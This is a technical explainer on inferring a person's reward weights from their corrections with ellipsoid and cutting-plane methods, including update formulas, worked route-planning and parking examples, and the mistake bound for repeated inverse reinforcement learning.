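# Learning a human reward parameter from pairwise corrections with ellipsoid methods

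## What it means to learn a reward from corrections

Learning a reward from corrections is a machine learning problem in which an agent acts on a person's behalf without knowing how the person weighs the features of an action, such as speed against comfort. The agent has to infer these weights from the times the person overrules it. One family of solutions is geometric and keeps track of all the weights that still fit the person's choices, discarding some after each correction. Ellipsoid methods belong to this family and are named after the shape that encloses the remaining weights.

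The usual example is a navigation service that recommends one route between two points, as described in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021). The service can look up each route's travel time, traffic, number of turns and total distance, but it has no data on how many extra minutes a particular user would travel to avoid a turn. Its only evidence is whether the user followed the recommendation and, if not, which route the user took instead.

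### From one choice to a half-space

Take just two features, minutes and turns. The service proposes route b, which takes 20 minutes and has 12 turns. The user drives route a, which takes 24 minutes and has 3 turns. As vectors, x_b = (20, 12) and x_a = (24, 3). Suppose the user values any route x at θ*·x, the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight. The vector θ* is the reward parameter. It has d entries, one per feature, and here both are presumably negative. Preferring a to b then means

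θ*·(x_a − x_b) ≥ 0.

The difference vector δ = x_a − x_b is (4, −9), so the user accepted four more minutes to avoid nine turns. If each minute has a penalty of 1, each turn must have a penalty of at least 4/9, equivalent to about 27 seconds of driving.

Each candidate θ is a point in d-dimensional space. The points with θ·δ = 0 form a hyperplane, and the choice leaves only the half-space on one side of it. Each further correction gives another half-space. The points that lie in all of them form the knowledge set, the reward parameters not yet ruled out.

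The hyperplane also never leaves the agent's estimate θ̂ and the true weights θ* strictly on the same side, provided the agent proposes the best action under θ̂. Its proposal then gives θ̂·δ ≤ 0, while the human's choice gives θ*·δ ≥ 0. Say the service had guessed the weights (−1, −0.2). It proposed route b because this guess values b at −22.4 and route a at −24.6. The guess therefore gives δ a value of −2.2, so the correction rules it out. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) builds on this pair of inequalities. In its example, a resident recommends treatments and then sees what the attending physician does. The attending need not pick the best treatment on offer, only one at least as good as the resident's proposal.

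If the user follows the recommendation, δ is zero and there is no cut. What the agent can infer from this depends on the user. A user who always takes the best route has confirmed that the proposal beats every alternative, which the agent had already predicted. A user who only promises to do no worse than the proposal could accept bad routes forever, so Gollapudi and colleagues require at least two recommendations per round in their version with such a user.

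The inequality depends on several assumptions. The reward is linear in the features, so it can't represent a user who minds turns only in heavy traffic unless the designer adds a feature for that combination. The agent knows the features, and θ* stays the same from round to round. The basic methods also assume that the human never makes a mistake.

That last assumption is the easiest to check against data. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) took logs of 16 undergraduates answering questions with Google and moved the results each student clicked to the top of the list. They then used relevance judgements from five assessors to compare the new ranking with the original. The new ranking was better on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%. On most of the rest, the clicks left the ranking unchanged. So with this kind of indirect feedback,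 roughly one inequality in ten would point the wrong way.

### What choices cannot reveal

Doubling every weight in θ* doubles each θ*·δ without changing its sign, so both parameters are consistent with the same choices. Geometrically, every cutting hyperplane passes through the origin, so the half-spaces intersect in a cone, which contains the whole ray from the origin through any of its points. The zero vector is never cut away, because a person with those weights would be indifferent among all options and could have chosen any of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the unknown scale to the choice of measuring a reward in dollars or cents.

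A separate, known reward restores the scale of θ*. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) adds a known reward R for each task to the human's private θ*, so a choice implies (θ* + R)·δ ≥ 0. Suppose route a also carries a three-dollar toll and the service knows that the user counts a dollar as one unit of reward. Taking route a now implies θ*·δ ≥ 3. The hyperplane bounding this constraint does not pass through the origin, so doubling θ* can change what the user does.

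Much of this work models behaviour over time as a Markov decision process. The process has states, actions, a starting distribution over states, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. Each state has a reward, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. A policy assigns an action to every state. In the normalised form that Amin and colleagues use, a policy's value is the sum over states of each state's reward times the share of discounted time the policy spends there. These shares form a vector x, so the linear model still applies, with an entire policy treated as a single "action" and one weight in θ* for each state.

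Amin and colleagues treat two rewards θ and θ′ as behaviourally equivalent if they make the same policies optimal in every environment and under every task reward R. They prove that this happens exactly when θ and θ′ differ by the same constant in every state. One direction is easy to show. The shares of time a policy spends in each state add up to 1, so adding a constant c to every state's reward adds c to every policy's value and doesn't change how the policies rank.

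For the converse, suppose θ − θ′ is not constant, so it is smaller in some state i than in some state j. Let the task reward be R = −θ′. An agent with reward θ′ then gets zero in every state, so all policies are optimal for it, while an agent with reward θ gets θ − θ′. In an environment where the agent in i can either stay or move to j permanently, staying is optimal under θ′ but not under θ, so the two rewards are not equivalent.

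This is consistent with the earlier point about scale. Amin and Singh's 2016 setting had no separate R, so rescaling or shifting the rewards leaves behaviour unchanged. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same incentives. Once R can vary, only the shift can't be determined from behaviour, and Amin and colleagues remove it by setting the reward of one reference state to zero.

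Amin and Singh regard ambiguities of this sort as a matter of representation. They separate them from a more practical kind, in which the human's choices so far do not distinguish two rewards that differ. For example, if every route in a town has the same toll, the user's choices there will not show how they feel about tolls, but their choices in a town where tolls vary might. More generally, if v·x is the same for every available action, then v·δ = 0 and the choices give no information about θ* along v.

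### Who picks the two options

In the navigation example, the agent proposes and the human corrects. Shivaswamy and Joachims called this protocol coactive learning, and one of their examples is a customer who rents a different film from the one recommended. A current example is a user editing a writing assistant's draft. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) treat the edited text as preferred to the original, and they stress that users make such edits because they need the text themselves. Comparison data more often come from annotators whom a developer pays to judge pairs of responses.

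A person can also push a robot while it moves. Losey and Bajcsy (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat the push as evidence about what the person wants. They observe that robots usually treat it as a disturbance and return to their old behaviour once the person lets go. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, use only the direction of the push, and assume that a small change to the robot's motion in that direction would lower its cost by the person's standard. The person never shows a complete alternative motion, so there is no second feature vector to subtract. A push still gives a half-space of candidate weights, because the cost, and therefore its rate of change along the push, is linear in the weights.

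The algorithm can also choose both options and ask a person which is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison should give the most information about the reward weights. But that pair may be a poor question, since two equally good options are hard to compare, so *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also takes into account how confidently a human can answer.

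The protocols differ in who controls δ. An algorithm that asks questions sets the orientation of the hyperplane, and the human chooses only the side. With proposals and pushes, δ depends on the situation and the human, so a worst-case guarantee has to hold for any δ that results. However, every question takes effort from the human, while an agent that proposes well needs no correction.

### Finding θ* and acting well

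An agent could aim to find θ*, or only to act as well as someone who knows it. Suppose the agent has the second aim and the human always picks the best action. The agent's loss in a round is then θ*·δ, or (θ* + R)·δ if there is a task reward. A mistake is a round whose loss exceeds a tolerance ε, and regret is the sum of the losses over all rounds.

An accurate estimate θ̂ of θ* is enough for acting well because it keeps the loss θ*·δ small. Since θ̂·δ ≤ 0, the loss is at most (θ* − θ̂)·δ, which is at most the distance between θ* and θ̂ times the length of δ. The same bound holds with a task reward.

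Low loss does not imply that the agent has learned θ*. Amin and colleagues point out that if the same task repeats, the agent can copy the human's first demonstration and make no further mistakes while knowing almost nothing about θ*. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm bounds the total loss without ruling out any candidate for θ*, and their bound on the distance to θ* is loose enough that the estimate may end up farther from θ* than it started.

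The right aim depends on what the reward is for. Jin and colleagues want to recover the true parameter. They object to regret because it measures only the value of the robot's motion, so it can't show that the learned objective is approaching the true one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a unique answer is often unnecessary, since all the rewards that fit the data may lead to the same behaviour. But the paper also shows that when rewards depend on the state that follows an action, a reward learned under one set of dynamics can be essentially unconstrained under another.

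### Sets of candidates and probabilities

Most current work on learning from preferences fits a probabilistic model of choice instead of keeping a set of surviving candidates. The model is usually Bradley-Terry, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as the canonical basis for a reward model. With a linear reward, it gives the human a probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ·δ)) of choosing a over b, so the choice is nearly random when the rewards are close and nearly certain when they are far apart. The learner then looks for the θ that makes the recorded choices most likely, or maintains a probability distribution over θ. A surprising choice makes some candidates less plausible but eliminates none, whereas one wrong choice can permanently remove θ* from a knowledge set. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people sometimes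 get even easy comparisons wrong. Skalse and colleagues show that with unlimited data, Bradley-Terry choices determine more about the reward than perfect choices do, because how often a person picks a over b depends on the size of the reward gap as well as its sign. This advantage requires people to err exactly as the formula describes. The half-space approach assumes only that the human chooses correctly, and that assumption supports guarantees that hold for any sequence of situations.

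### Why the human's interventions are the cost

Human attention is scarcer than computing time. Christiano and colleagues note that reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score directly. Their method asked for feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Contractors took three to five seconds for an average comparison, and the experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. When the feedback is a correction, there is a second reason to count it, because each correction marks a mistake by the agent. Amin and colleagues call these mistakes "surprises" to the human and aim to minimise them. Misra and colleagues also consider the size of each correction, penalising the agent according to how much of the draft the user had to change.

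A count of corrections omits the effort of watching, because in the 2017 protocol the human has to judge every proposal, including the acceptable ones. Amin and colleagues answer that the human only has to say whether the loss is above ε, and that a flaw the human doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This seems fair for a flaw like a clumsy route, but it is less convincing for harm that shows up late.

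They connect their problem to a worry in AI safety called the misspecified reward, where a designer writes down a goal and leaves out something people care about. In their example of a self-driving car, a reward R for parallel parking is easy to write, but a car that maximises it may park neatly and box in its neighbours. θ* includes the courtesy that R leaves out, and in their account it also covers a person's health, finances, and moral and legal principles. The agent infers θ* from corrections, so nobody has to write it down. Their algorithm encloses the remaining candidates for θ* in an ellipsoid, which it updates after each mistake.

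This moves part of the designer's work from setting the weights to choosing the features. If no feature measures whether the neighbouring cars can get out, considerate and inconsiderate parking have the same feature vector, so δ is zero and the car won't learn the difference however often the human corrects it.

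## How one choice cuts an ellipsoid

The exact knowledge set becomes harder to describe as corrections accumulate, because each new half-space can add a flat face to it. An ellipsoid always has the same kind of description: a centre c, which is one candidate for the reward parameter, and a symmetric, positive definite d × d matrix P. It consists of every θ with

(θ − c)ᵀP⁻¹(θ − c) ≤ 1.

The eigenvectors of P give the directions of the ellipsoid's axes, and the square roots of its eigenvalues give their half-lengths. With ten features, c and P contain 65 distinct numbers, no matter how many corrections the human has made. However, the ellipsoid usually contains some parameters that the human's choices have already ruled out.

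David Yudin, Arkadi Nemirovski and Naum Shor developed the ellipsoid method for convex optimisation in the 1970s. It became famous in 1979, when Leonid Khachiyan used it to give the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming.

### Why the cut passes through the centre

The agent takes c as its estimate of θ* and proposes the best action under it. As in the previous section, a correction then implies c·δ ≤ 0 and θ*·δ ≥ 0. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives

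(θ* − c)·δ ≥ 0.

So θ* lies in the half of the ellipsoid that δ points towards, and the agent can discard the other half. The plane between the halves passes through c, which makes this a central cut. A known task reward R doesn't change the argument, because R·δ appears in both inequalities and cancels, as the proof by Amin and colleagues shows.

Without a task reward, the correction rules out every θ with θ·δ < 0, a region whose boundary passes through the origin. The central cut uses a parallel boundary through c. If c·δ < 0, this cut is weaker than the correction allows, and the agent keeps a slab of parameters, those with c·δ ≤ θ·δ < 0, that it could have discarded.

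### The smallest ellipsoid around the kept half

Half an ellipsoid is not an ellipsoid, so the agent replaces it with its minimum-volume enclosing ellipsoid (MVEE), also known as the Löwner-John ellipsoid. For d ≥ 2, the new centre and matrix are

c' = c + Pδ / ((d+1)√(δᵀPδ))

P' = d²/(d²−1) · (P − 2/(d+1) · PδδᵀP/(δᵀPδ)).

The quantity √(δᵀPδ) is the largest value of (θ − c)·δ inside the ellipsoid. It equals the ellipsoid's half-width in the direction of δ times the length of δ. This maximum occurs at c + Pδ/√(δᵀPδ), and the centre moves 1/(d+1) of the way towards that point. If earlier corrections have tilted the ellipsoid, Pδ can have nonzero entries where δ has zeros. A choice between two routes that differ only in their turns can then also change the estimated penalty per minute.

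The subtraction in the second formula makes the ellipsoid narrower along the cut direction. The factor d²/(d²−1), which is slightly more than 1, makes it wider in the other directions. With a single feature, the ellipsoid is an interval, and the cut halves it.

*Convex Optimization* (2014) derives these formulas from the unit ball. That case is enough, because a linear change of coordinates and a shift turn any ellipsoid into the unit ball and multiply all volumes by the same number. Let w be the unit vector in the direction of δ, and keep the half of the ball where w·θ ≥ 0. By symmetry, the new centre is tw for some t, with one half-axis of length a along w and d − 1 half-axes of length b across it. A tight fit has to touch the half-ball at its tip, w, and around the rim of its flat face. Touching the tip requires a = 1 − t. Touching the rim requires t²/a² + 1/b² = 1, which gives b = (1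 − t)/√(1 − 2t). The volume relative to the ball is a·b^(d−1), which is smallest at t = 1/(d+1). The half-axes are then

a = d/(d+1) and b = d/√(d²−1).

It remains to check that this ellipsoid contains the whole half-ball and not just the tip and the rim. A remark in *An Oblivious Ellipsoid Algorithm for Solving a System of (In)Feasible Linear Inequalities* (2019) leads to a short proof. Write s for w·θ. Every point of the half-ball satisfies |θ|² ≤ 1, and because s is between 0 and 1, it also satisfies s(s − 1) ≤ 0. Add 2/(d−1) times the second inequality to the first:

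|θ|² + 2/(d−1) · s(s − 1) ≤ 1.

Completing the square in s turns this into the inequality that defines the new ellipsoid, so every point of the half-ball satisfies it.

The volume bound follows from the two half-lengths. The logarithm of a·b^(d−1) is

ln(1 − 1/(d+1)) + (d−1)/2 · ln(1 + 1/(d²−1)).

Since ln(1 + x) ≤ x, the first term is at most −1/(d+1) and the second is at most 1/(2(d+1)). Their sum is at most −1/(2(d+1)), so each central cut multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). Amin and colleagues take this lemma from the linear programming literature. *Convex Optimization* gives the slightly tighter bound e^(−1/(2d)).

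The exact volume ratio a·b^(d−1) is the same for every central cut, regardless of the direction of δ. With ten features it is 0.951, so halving the volume takes 14 corrections. An ellipsoid half as wide in every direction has 1/1,024 of the volume, and reaching that volume takes 139 corrections. For d features the number is about 1.4d², which is where the d² in guarantees for ellipsoid methods comes from. Because the ratio is fixed, a lucky correction shrinks the volume no more than an unlucky one. *Convex Optimization* describes the method as too rigid to benefit from easy problems, and gives this as the main reason why practitioners almost never use it for optimisation.

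### Two cuts in the plane

Start with two features and the unit disc, so c = (0, 0) and P is the identity matrix. Suppose the first correction has δ = (1, 0), which means that the first weight is not negative. The formulas give

c' = (1/3, 0) and P' = diag(4/9, 4/3).

The new ellipse has half-axes of 0.67 and 1.15. Its area is 0.77 times that of the disc, below the bound of e^(−1/6), or about 0.85. The ellipse is shorter along the first axis but longer along the second, even though the correction did not concern the second axis. The ellipse has to bulge at the top and bottom to enclose the half-disc more tightly on its round side.

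Suppose the second correction has δ = (0, 1), so the second weight is not negative either. The centre moves to (0.33, 0.38), and both diagonal entries of the new matrix are 16/27. The new ellipsoid is a disc of radius 0.77, and its area is again 0.77 times the previous area.

In this example c·δ is zero both times, so the central cuts remove exactly what the corrections rule out. The exact knowledge set is a quarter of the original disc, with an area of 0.79, while the enclosing disc has an area of 1.86. The enclosing disc contains (−0.4, 0.4), which the first correction ruled out and which was outside the first ellipse. It also contains (1.1, 0.4), which was outside the original disc. So successive ellipsoids are not nested, and a parameter removed by one cut can be inside a later ellipsoid. Their volume still falls with each cut, and θ* stays inside.

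The lengthening matters more when many corrections concern the same feature. This can happen when a known task reward varies, such as a toll that changes from day to day, because each correction then compares the same weight with a different threshold. After ten central cuts along the first axis, the ellipse has only 7% of the original disc's area. Its half-width is 0.017 in that direction but 4.2 in the other, about four times what it was at the start. A small volume therefore does not mean that the agent knows every weight well. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) limits this kind of distortion by leaving its set unchanged after rounds in which the agent's action was nearly optimal.

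### Deep cuts, shallow cuts and skipped updates

A cut need not pass through the centre. Its depth α is its distance from c as a fraction of the half-width, so that the kept region is

(θ − c)·δ ≥ α√(δᵀPδ).

A central cut has α = 0. If α is between 0 and 1, the cut is deep, and the agent discards the centre along with more than half the volume. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) reserves the term shallow for α between −1/d and 0, where the centre stays in the kept region. The MVEE formulas for any depth from −1/d up to 1 are

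c' = c + (1 + dα)/(d+1) · Pδ/√(δᵀPδ)

P' = d²(1−α²)/(d²−1) · (P − 2(1 + dα)/((d+1)(1+α)) · PδδᵀP/(δᵀPδ)).

The navigation service from the previous section shows how much more a deep cut can remove than a central cut. The service's guess was (−1, −0.2), and the user's correction had δ = (4, −9). Suppose the service's ellipse is a disc of radius 0.5 around this guess. At the guess, θ·δ is −2.2, and √(δᵀPδ) is 4.92, so the boundary θ·δ = 0 lies at a depth of 0.45. Cutting there leaves an ellipse with 38% of the disc's area, whereas a central cut leaves 77%.

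The two cuts also lead to different recommendations. After the central cut, the new centre is about (−0.93, −0.35), which still gives δ a negative value, so the service would recommend the same route again and need the same correction. After the deep cut, the centre is about (−0.87, −0.49), and the service would recommend the route that the user chose. After a full-depth cut, the new centre always lies inside the kept region, so the agent never needs the same correction twice in a row.

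Amin and colleagues nonetheless use central cuts, which are enough for their guarantee. The guarantee has to cover the case where c·δ is zero or barely negative every time, and in that case a deep cut is hardly better than a central one.

Shallow cuts arise when the agent proposes something other than the best action for c. They also arise when it has to leave a margin for doubtful answers, and for this reason *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* expects only shallow cuts. Many of them are useless for updating an ellipsoid. Suppose the cut leaves the centre inside by a fraction s of the half-width. Moving the centre of a unit ball by a small distance t into the kept region shortens the axis along the cut direction by the fraction t. But the ellipsoid still has to reach the rim of the cut, so each of the other d − 1 axes must lengthen by about the fraction ts/(1 − s).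 The volume falls only if

(d − 1)s/(1 − s) < 1,

which is the same as s < 1/d. If s is 1/d or more, the smallest ellipsoid around the kept region is the one that the agent already has.

The agent loses a good deal of information when a cut leaves the MVEE unchanged. In the plane, a cut at s = 1/2 removes about a fifth of a disc, and the MVEE is still the whole disc. In ten dimensions, a cut at s = 1/10 removes 37% of the ball without changing the MVEE. The agent has to check whether α is below −1/d before it updates, because in that case the formulas produce a smaller ellipsoid that leaves out part of the kept region and may leave out θ*.

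In the navigation example, suppose the service's centre had been (−1, −0.8) and it had proposed the 12-turn route anyway. Under the service's estimate, the user's choice would then be worth 3.2 more than the proposal, so the choice would only confirm what the estimate already implied. With the same disc radius, s is 0.65, which is above 1/2, so the service should skip the update.

The algorithm must also skip the update when δ = 0, because there is no cutting plane and the formulas would divide by zero. Both reasons are geometric, but Amin and colleagues also skip the update when the loss is within the tolerance ε.

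### Choosing the point to cut through

The inequality (θ* − c)·δ ≥ 0 holds for any estimate c if the agent proposes the best action under c. So an agent could store the exact knowledge set, with all its faces, and choose c inside it so that every cut removes a large share of the set.

The centroid is a natural point to cut through. Levin and Newman independently proposed this in 1965, using a theorem that Grünbaum had proved in 1960. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) states that any half-space containing the centroid of a d-dimensional convex body contains at least (d/(d+1))^d of its volume. A cut through the centroid therefore leaves at most 1 − (d/(d+1))^d of the volume, which is below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, in every dimension. A triangle is the worst case in the plane. A line through its centroid parallel to one side divides it into a smaller triangle with 4/9 of the area and a trapezoid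 with 5/9.

Because the share removed does not shrink towards zero as d grows, the number of cuts needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to d instead of d². But Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* that computing the centroid of a set with flat faces can be #P-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast algorithm. Random sampling can approximate the centroid, but Xie and colleagues warn that it may take many samples.

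One method for a robot that learns safety limits from a person's corrections uses the centre of the maximum-volume inscribed ellipsoid. A standard convex program finds this ellipsoid, with one constraint for each face of the knowledge set. The centre can't be very close to the edge of the set in any direction, because the set fits inside a copy of the ellipsoid enlarged d times about that centre.

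Xie and colleagues state that a cut through the centre of the largest inscribed ellipsoid leaves at most 1 − 1/d of the knowledge set's volume, where d is the number of features. This can't be right for d = 2, where the limit would be half. In an equilateral triangle, the largest inscribed ellipse is the inscribed circle, whose centre is the centroid, and a cut through that point parallel to a side can leave 5/9 of the area. So the bound can hold only for three or more features. It also becomes weaker as d grows, and on its own it gives a number of cuts proportional to d², as with the enclosing ellipsoid.

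A better guarantee comes from measuring the inscribed ellipsoid itself. Zhou (2026), in *Sharp Volume Contraction of a Centrally Cut John Ellipsoid*, proves that after a central cut, the largest ellipsoid inside the remaining set has at most

½ · (d/(d−1))^((d−1)/2)

times the volume of the old one, for d ≥ 2. This factor is 0.71 in the plane and stays below √e/2, about 0.82, in every dimension. The triangle attains it too: if the inscribed circle has radius 1, the largest ellipse in the trapezoid has half-axes of 0.5 and 1.41. Zhou had found the limit √e/2 with two co-authors in earlier work, which answered a question that Khachiyan had raised, and checked the exact result with the proof assistant Lean. Since the factor stays clear of 1, the number of cuts is again proportional to d. The theorem assumes the exact centre, however, and a numerical solver finds only an approximation.

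The table compares the three choices. The second-to-last column gives the number of central cuts that guarantee a 1,024-fold reduction with ten features.

| Point the agent uses | Volume measured | Left after one cut, d = 2 | Left after one cut, d = 10 | Cuts for a 1,024-fold reduction | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the enclosing ellipsoid | Enclosing ellipsoid | 0.77 | 0.95 | 139 | About d² operations per cut |
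| Centroid | Knowledge set | At most 0.56 | At most 0.61 | 15 | Can be #P-hard; sampling approximates it |
| Centre of the largest inscribed ellipsoid | Inscribed ellipsoid | At most 0.71 | At most 0.80 | 32 | Convex program with one constraint per face |

The three rows measure different sets, so the counts show how the methods scale but do not predict how many corrections a person would make.

The inscribed ellipsoid takes more computation as corrections accumulate. Zhou cites a method whose number of operations grows roughly as N^3.5 for N faces, so doubling the faces means about eleven times as many operations. This is a serious problem in optimisation with thousands of cuts, but a person correcting a route planner or a robot makes perhaps a few dozen corrections, and needing fewer of them is probably worth the extra computation. The enclosing ellipsoid is more attractive when the agent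 has very little computing power or memory for updates. Vaidya's cutting-plane method of 1989, which uses another kind of centre, is a compromise. According to *Convex Optimization*, it needs on the order of d log d cuts, and its total computation grows no faster with d than that of the ellipsoid method.

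## Repeated inverse reinforcement learning with one update per mistake

Each central cut multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by a fixed factor below 1. This alone doesn't limit the number of corrections, because the volume can keep shrinking without reaching zero. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning for AI Safety*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) obtain a limit by having the agent update only after a mistake, defined as a loss above the tolerance ε. Every cut then leaves a small region around θ* inside the ellipsoid, so the volume has a positive minimum and the agent can make only finitely many mistakes.

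Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour. It is "repeated" here because the same human and agent go through a long series of tasks.

### The protocol and the algorithm

A task consists of a set of available actions, each with a feature vector x, and a known task reward R_t. The human values an action at (θ* + R_t)·x. The hidden θ* is the same in every task, but an adversary can choose a completely different set of actions and R_t each round, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the tasks being varied, typical or helpful. To set the scale, the analysis assumes that every weight in θ* lies between −1 and 1 and that the absolute values of the entries in each feature vector add up to at most 1.

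The algorithm runs as follows.

1. The agent starts from a set that is certain to contain θ*, here the cube of all weights between −1 and 1.
2. It encloses the cube in its MVEE, which is the ball of radius √d around the origin.
3. In each round t, the adversary reveals the available actions and R_t.
4. The agent takes the ellipsoid's centre c_t as its estimate and proposes the best action under c_t + R_t.
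5. If the loss exceeds ε, the human shows the best action. The agent computes δ, keeps the half of the ellipsoid where (θ − c_t)·δ ≥ 0, and encloses that half in a new MVEE.
6. Otherwise the human shows nothing, and the ellipsoid stays as it is.

The paper's listing omits R_t, so the agent maximises only c_t·x. The proof assumes the version with R_t, and the paper's second algorithm includes it. Implementing the listing as printed can eliminate the true weight. Suppose there is a single feature, with two actions x = 0 and x = 1, a centre of −0.2, a task reward of 0.8 and a true weight of −0.5. An agent that ignores R_t picks x = 0. The human prefers x = 1, which is worth 0.3, so the cut keeps only weights from −0.2 upwards and removes the true one. An agent that includes R_t picks x = 1 and makes no mistake.

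The first centre is the origin, so the agent maximises R_t before any correction. For the self-driving car that parks neatly and blocks its neighbours, let the two features be neatness and obstruction, with R = (1, 0) and θ* = (0, −0.5). The car can park obstructively, with features (0.6, 0.4), or considerately, with features (0.5, 0). It chooses the obstructive option because that option scores 0.6 under R, against 0.5 for the other. The human values the two options at 0.4 and 0.5, so the loss is 0.1. This exceeds ε = 0.05 and counts as a mistake, and the correction gives δ = (−0.1, −0.4). The central cut moves the centre to about (−0.11, −0.46). The car now values the obstructive option at 0.35 and the considerate one at 0.44, so it would park considerately in the same situation.

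### From decision processes to feature vectors

In a Markov decision process the action is a whole policy, and its features are the shares of discounted time the policy spends in each state. Since θ* is zero in the reference state, Amin and colleagues drop that state from every vector and subtract its task reward from that of every other state. Because the shares add up to 1, this lowers every policy's value by the same amount, so the losses don't change. A process with 11 states therefore becomes a problem with d = 10.

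With two actions in each of the 11 states, there are 2,048 policies, and each additional state doubles that number. The mistake bound depends only on d and ε, not on the number of policies. The agent also does not need to list the policies, because standard planning methods find the best one for any given reward.

In larger problems, the reward is usually a linear function of a few features of each state. The same conversion works, and d is then the number of features, regardless of the number of states. To keep the entries small enough, Amin and colleagues divide the feature vectors by d, which also divides every loss by d. A tolerance of 0.1 in the original units therefore becomes 0.01 when d = 10.

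### Why the mistakes must stop

After a mistake, the human's choice gives (θ* + R_t)·δ > ε instead of only ≥ 0, and the agent's proposal gives (c_t + R_t)·δ ≤ 0 as before. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

(θ* − c_t)·δ > ε.

So θ* is on the side that the agent keeps, and it isn't close to the cutting plane. Any parameter θ that the cut removes has (θ − c_t)·δ < 0. (The paper prints θ + c_t at this step, but the argument needs the minus sign.) Subtracting again gives

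ε < (θ* − θ)·δ ≤ 2 · max_j |θ*_j − θ_j|.

The factor 2 comes from the length convention, under which the absolute entries of δ, a difference of two feature vectors, sum to at most 2. Every parameter the cut removes therefore differs from θ* by more than ε/2 in at least one weight. Equivalently, no cut removes any point of the cube centered at θ* with half-side ε/2.

Part of that small cube may lie outside the original one. In the worst case θ* is a corner of the original cube, and the part inside is a cube with half-side ε/4. It contains a ball of radius ε/4, which the ellipsoid must contain forever. The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius √d, so its volume can fall by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)^d. Each mistake multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). After M mistakes,

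M/(2(d+1)) ≤ d·ln(4√d/ε), and so M ≤ 2d(d+1)·ln(4√d/ε).

For ten features and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes over any number of rounds. A tighter calculation, which uses the exact volume factor for ten features and the volume of the surviving cube instead of the ball inside it, lowers the limit to 846. A user who corrected the agent once a day could still be making corrections for more than two years.

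The limit grows much more slowly as ε shrinks than as d grows. Dividing the tolerance by ten raises the limit from 1,065 to 1,571, while doubling the number of features raises it to about 4,350.

### What the human has to show

Amin and colleagues assume that the human demonstrates the best action, but their proof only requires the demonstrated action to satisfy (θ* + R_t)·δ > ε, which holds for any action that beats the proposal by more than ε. The second inequality, (c_t + R_t)·δ ≤ 0, holds for every available action because the agent proposed the best one under its estimate. A driver who knows only a few good routes can therefore give a navigation service a valid correction, provided one of those routes beats the proposed route by more than ε.

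For such a driver, the limit of 1,065 applies to corrections. If the driver can't think of a route that is better by more than ε, the service's mistake goes uncorrected and can recur any number of times.

The human also has to apply the tolerance ε, because the agent can't compute the loss, which depends on θ*. To do so, the human must judge improvements in units where the largest possible weight is 1. People don't normally think in such units, so in practice ε is probably the loss at which someone gets annoyed enough to intervene.

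### Why the agent skips small corrections

Suppose the human corrects every flaw, and one correction gains only g < ε. The same subtraction gives (θ* − c_t)·δ ≥ g, so the cut is still valid and keeps θ* in the set. But the cut is now guaranteed to keep only a cube of half-side g/2 around θ*. If the gains can be arbitrarily small, the volume has no positive lower bound, and the number of updates has no limit.

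With one feature, the knowledge set is an interval, and the agent's estimate is its midpoint. Unless the midpoint equals θ*, the adversary can choose a task reward that puts the decision threshold between the two, so the agent makes a mistake. Each correction halves the interval, but the next task can force another mistake in the same way. The losses fall at least as fast as the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so the total loss is at most 2 even with infinitely many corrections. This is a reason to bound the total loss rather than the number of corrections, as later algorithms do.

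With two or more features, learning from small corrections can also cause more large mistakes. In the plane, a central cut along one axis shortens the ellipse by a third in that direction and lengthens it by 15% in the other. The adversary can set tasks in which the agent's error on the first weight causes almost no loss. If the agent updates anyway, each correction stretches the ellipse along the second axis. A mistake about the second weight then moves the centre by a third of the ellipse's half-width in that direction. As long as the half-width is more than about six times ε, the centre can jump from slightly more than ε above the true weight to more than ε below it. A few more trivial corrections restore the half-width, and the adversary can repeat the cycle forever. So an agent that learns from every correction can make infinitely many mistakes above the tolerance, whereas the skipping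 rule allows only finitely many. The exact knowledge set avoids this problem because it never grows.

A flaw can last if its loss is too small to trigger an update. If ε had been 0.15 in the parking example, the loss of 0.1 would not have counted as a mistake, and the car would have kept blocking its neighbours every day.

### A deeper cut with the same guarantee

The agent could instead remove everything the correction rules out by cutting along the plane (θ + R_t)·δ = 0, which is parallel to the central cut through c_t. Amin and colleagues prove their bound only for the central cut, but a short derivation extends it to the parallel one.

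For any θ that the new cut keeps,

(θ − c_t)·δ = (θ + R_t)·δ − (c_t + R_t)·δ ≥ 0,

because the first term on the right is at least zero and the second is at most zero. The new cut therefore keeps nothing that the central cut would remove, which means it is never shallower. It also spares the same small cube. A parameter that it removes has (θ + R_t)·δ < 0, while θ* has (θ* + R_t)·δ > ε, so (θ* − θ)·δ > ε as before. Both halves of the proof go through, and the limit on mistakes is no higher.

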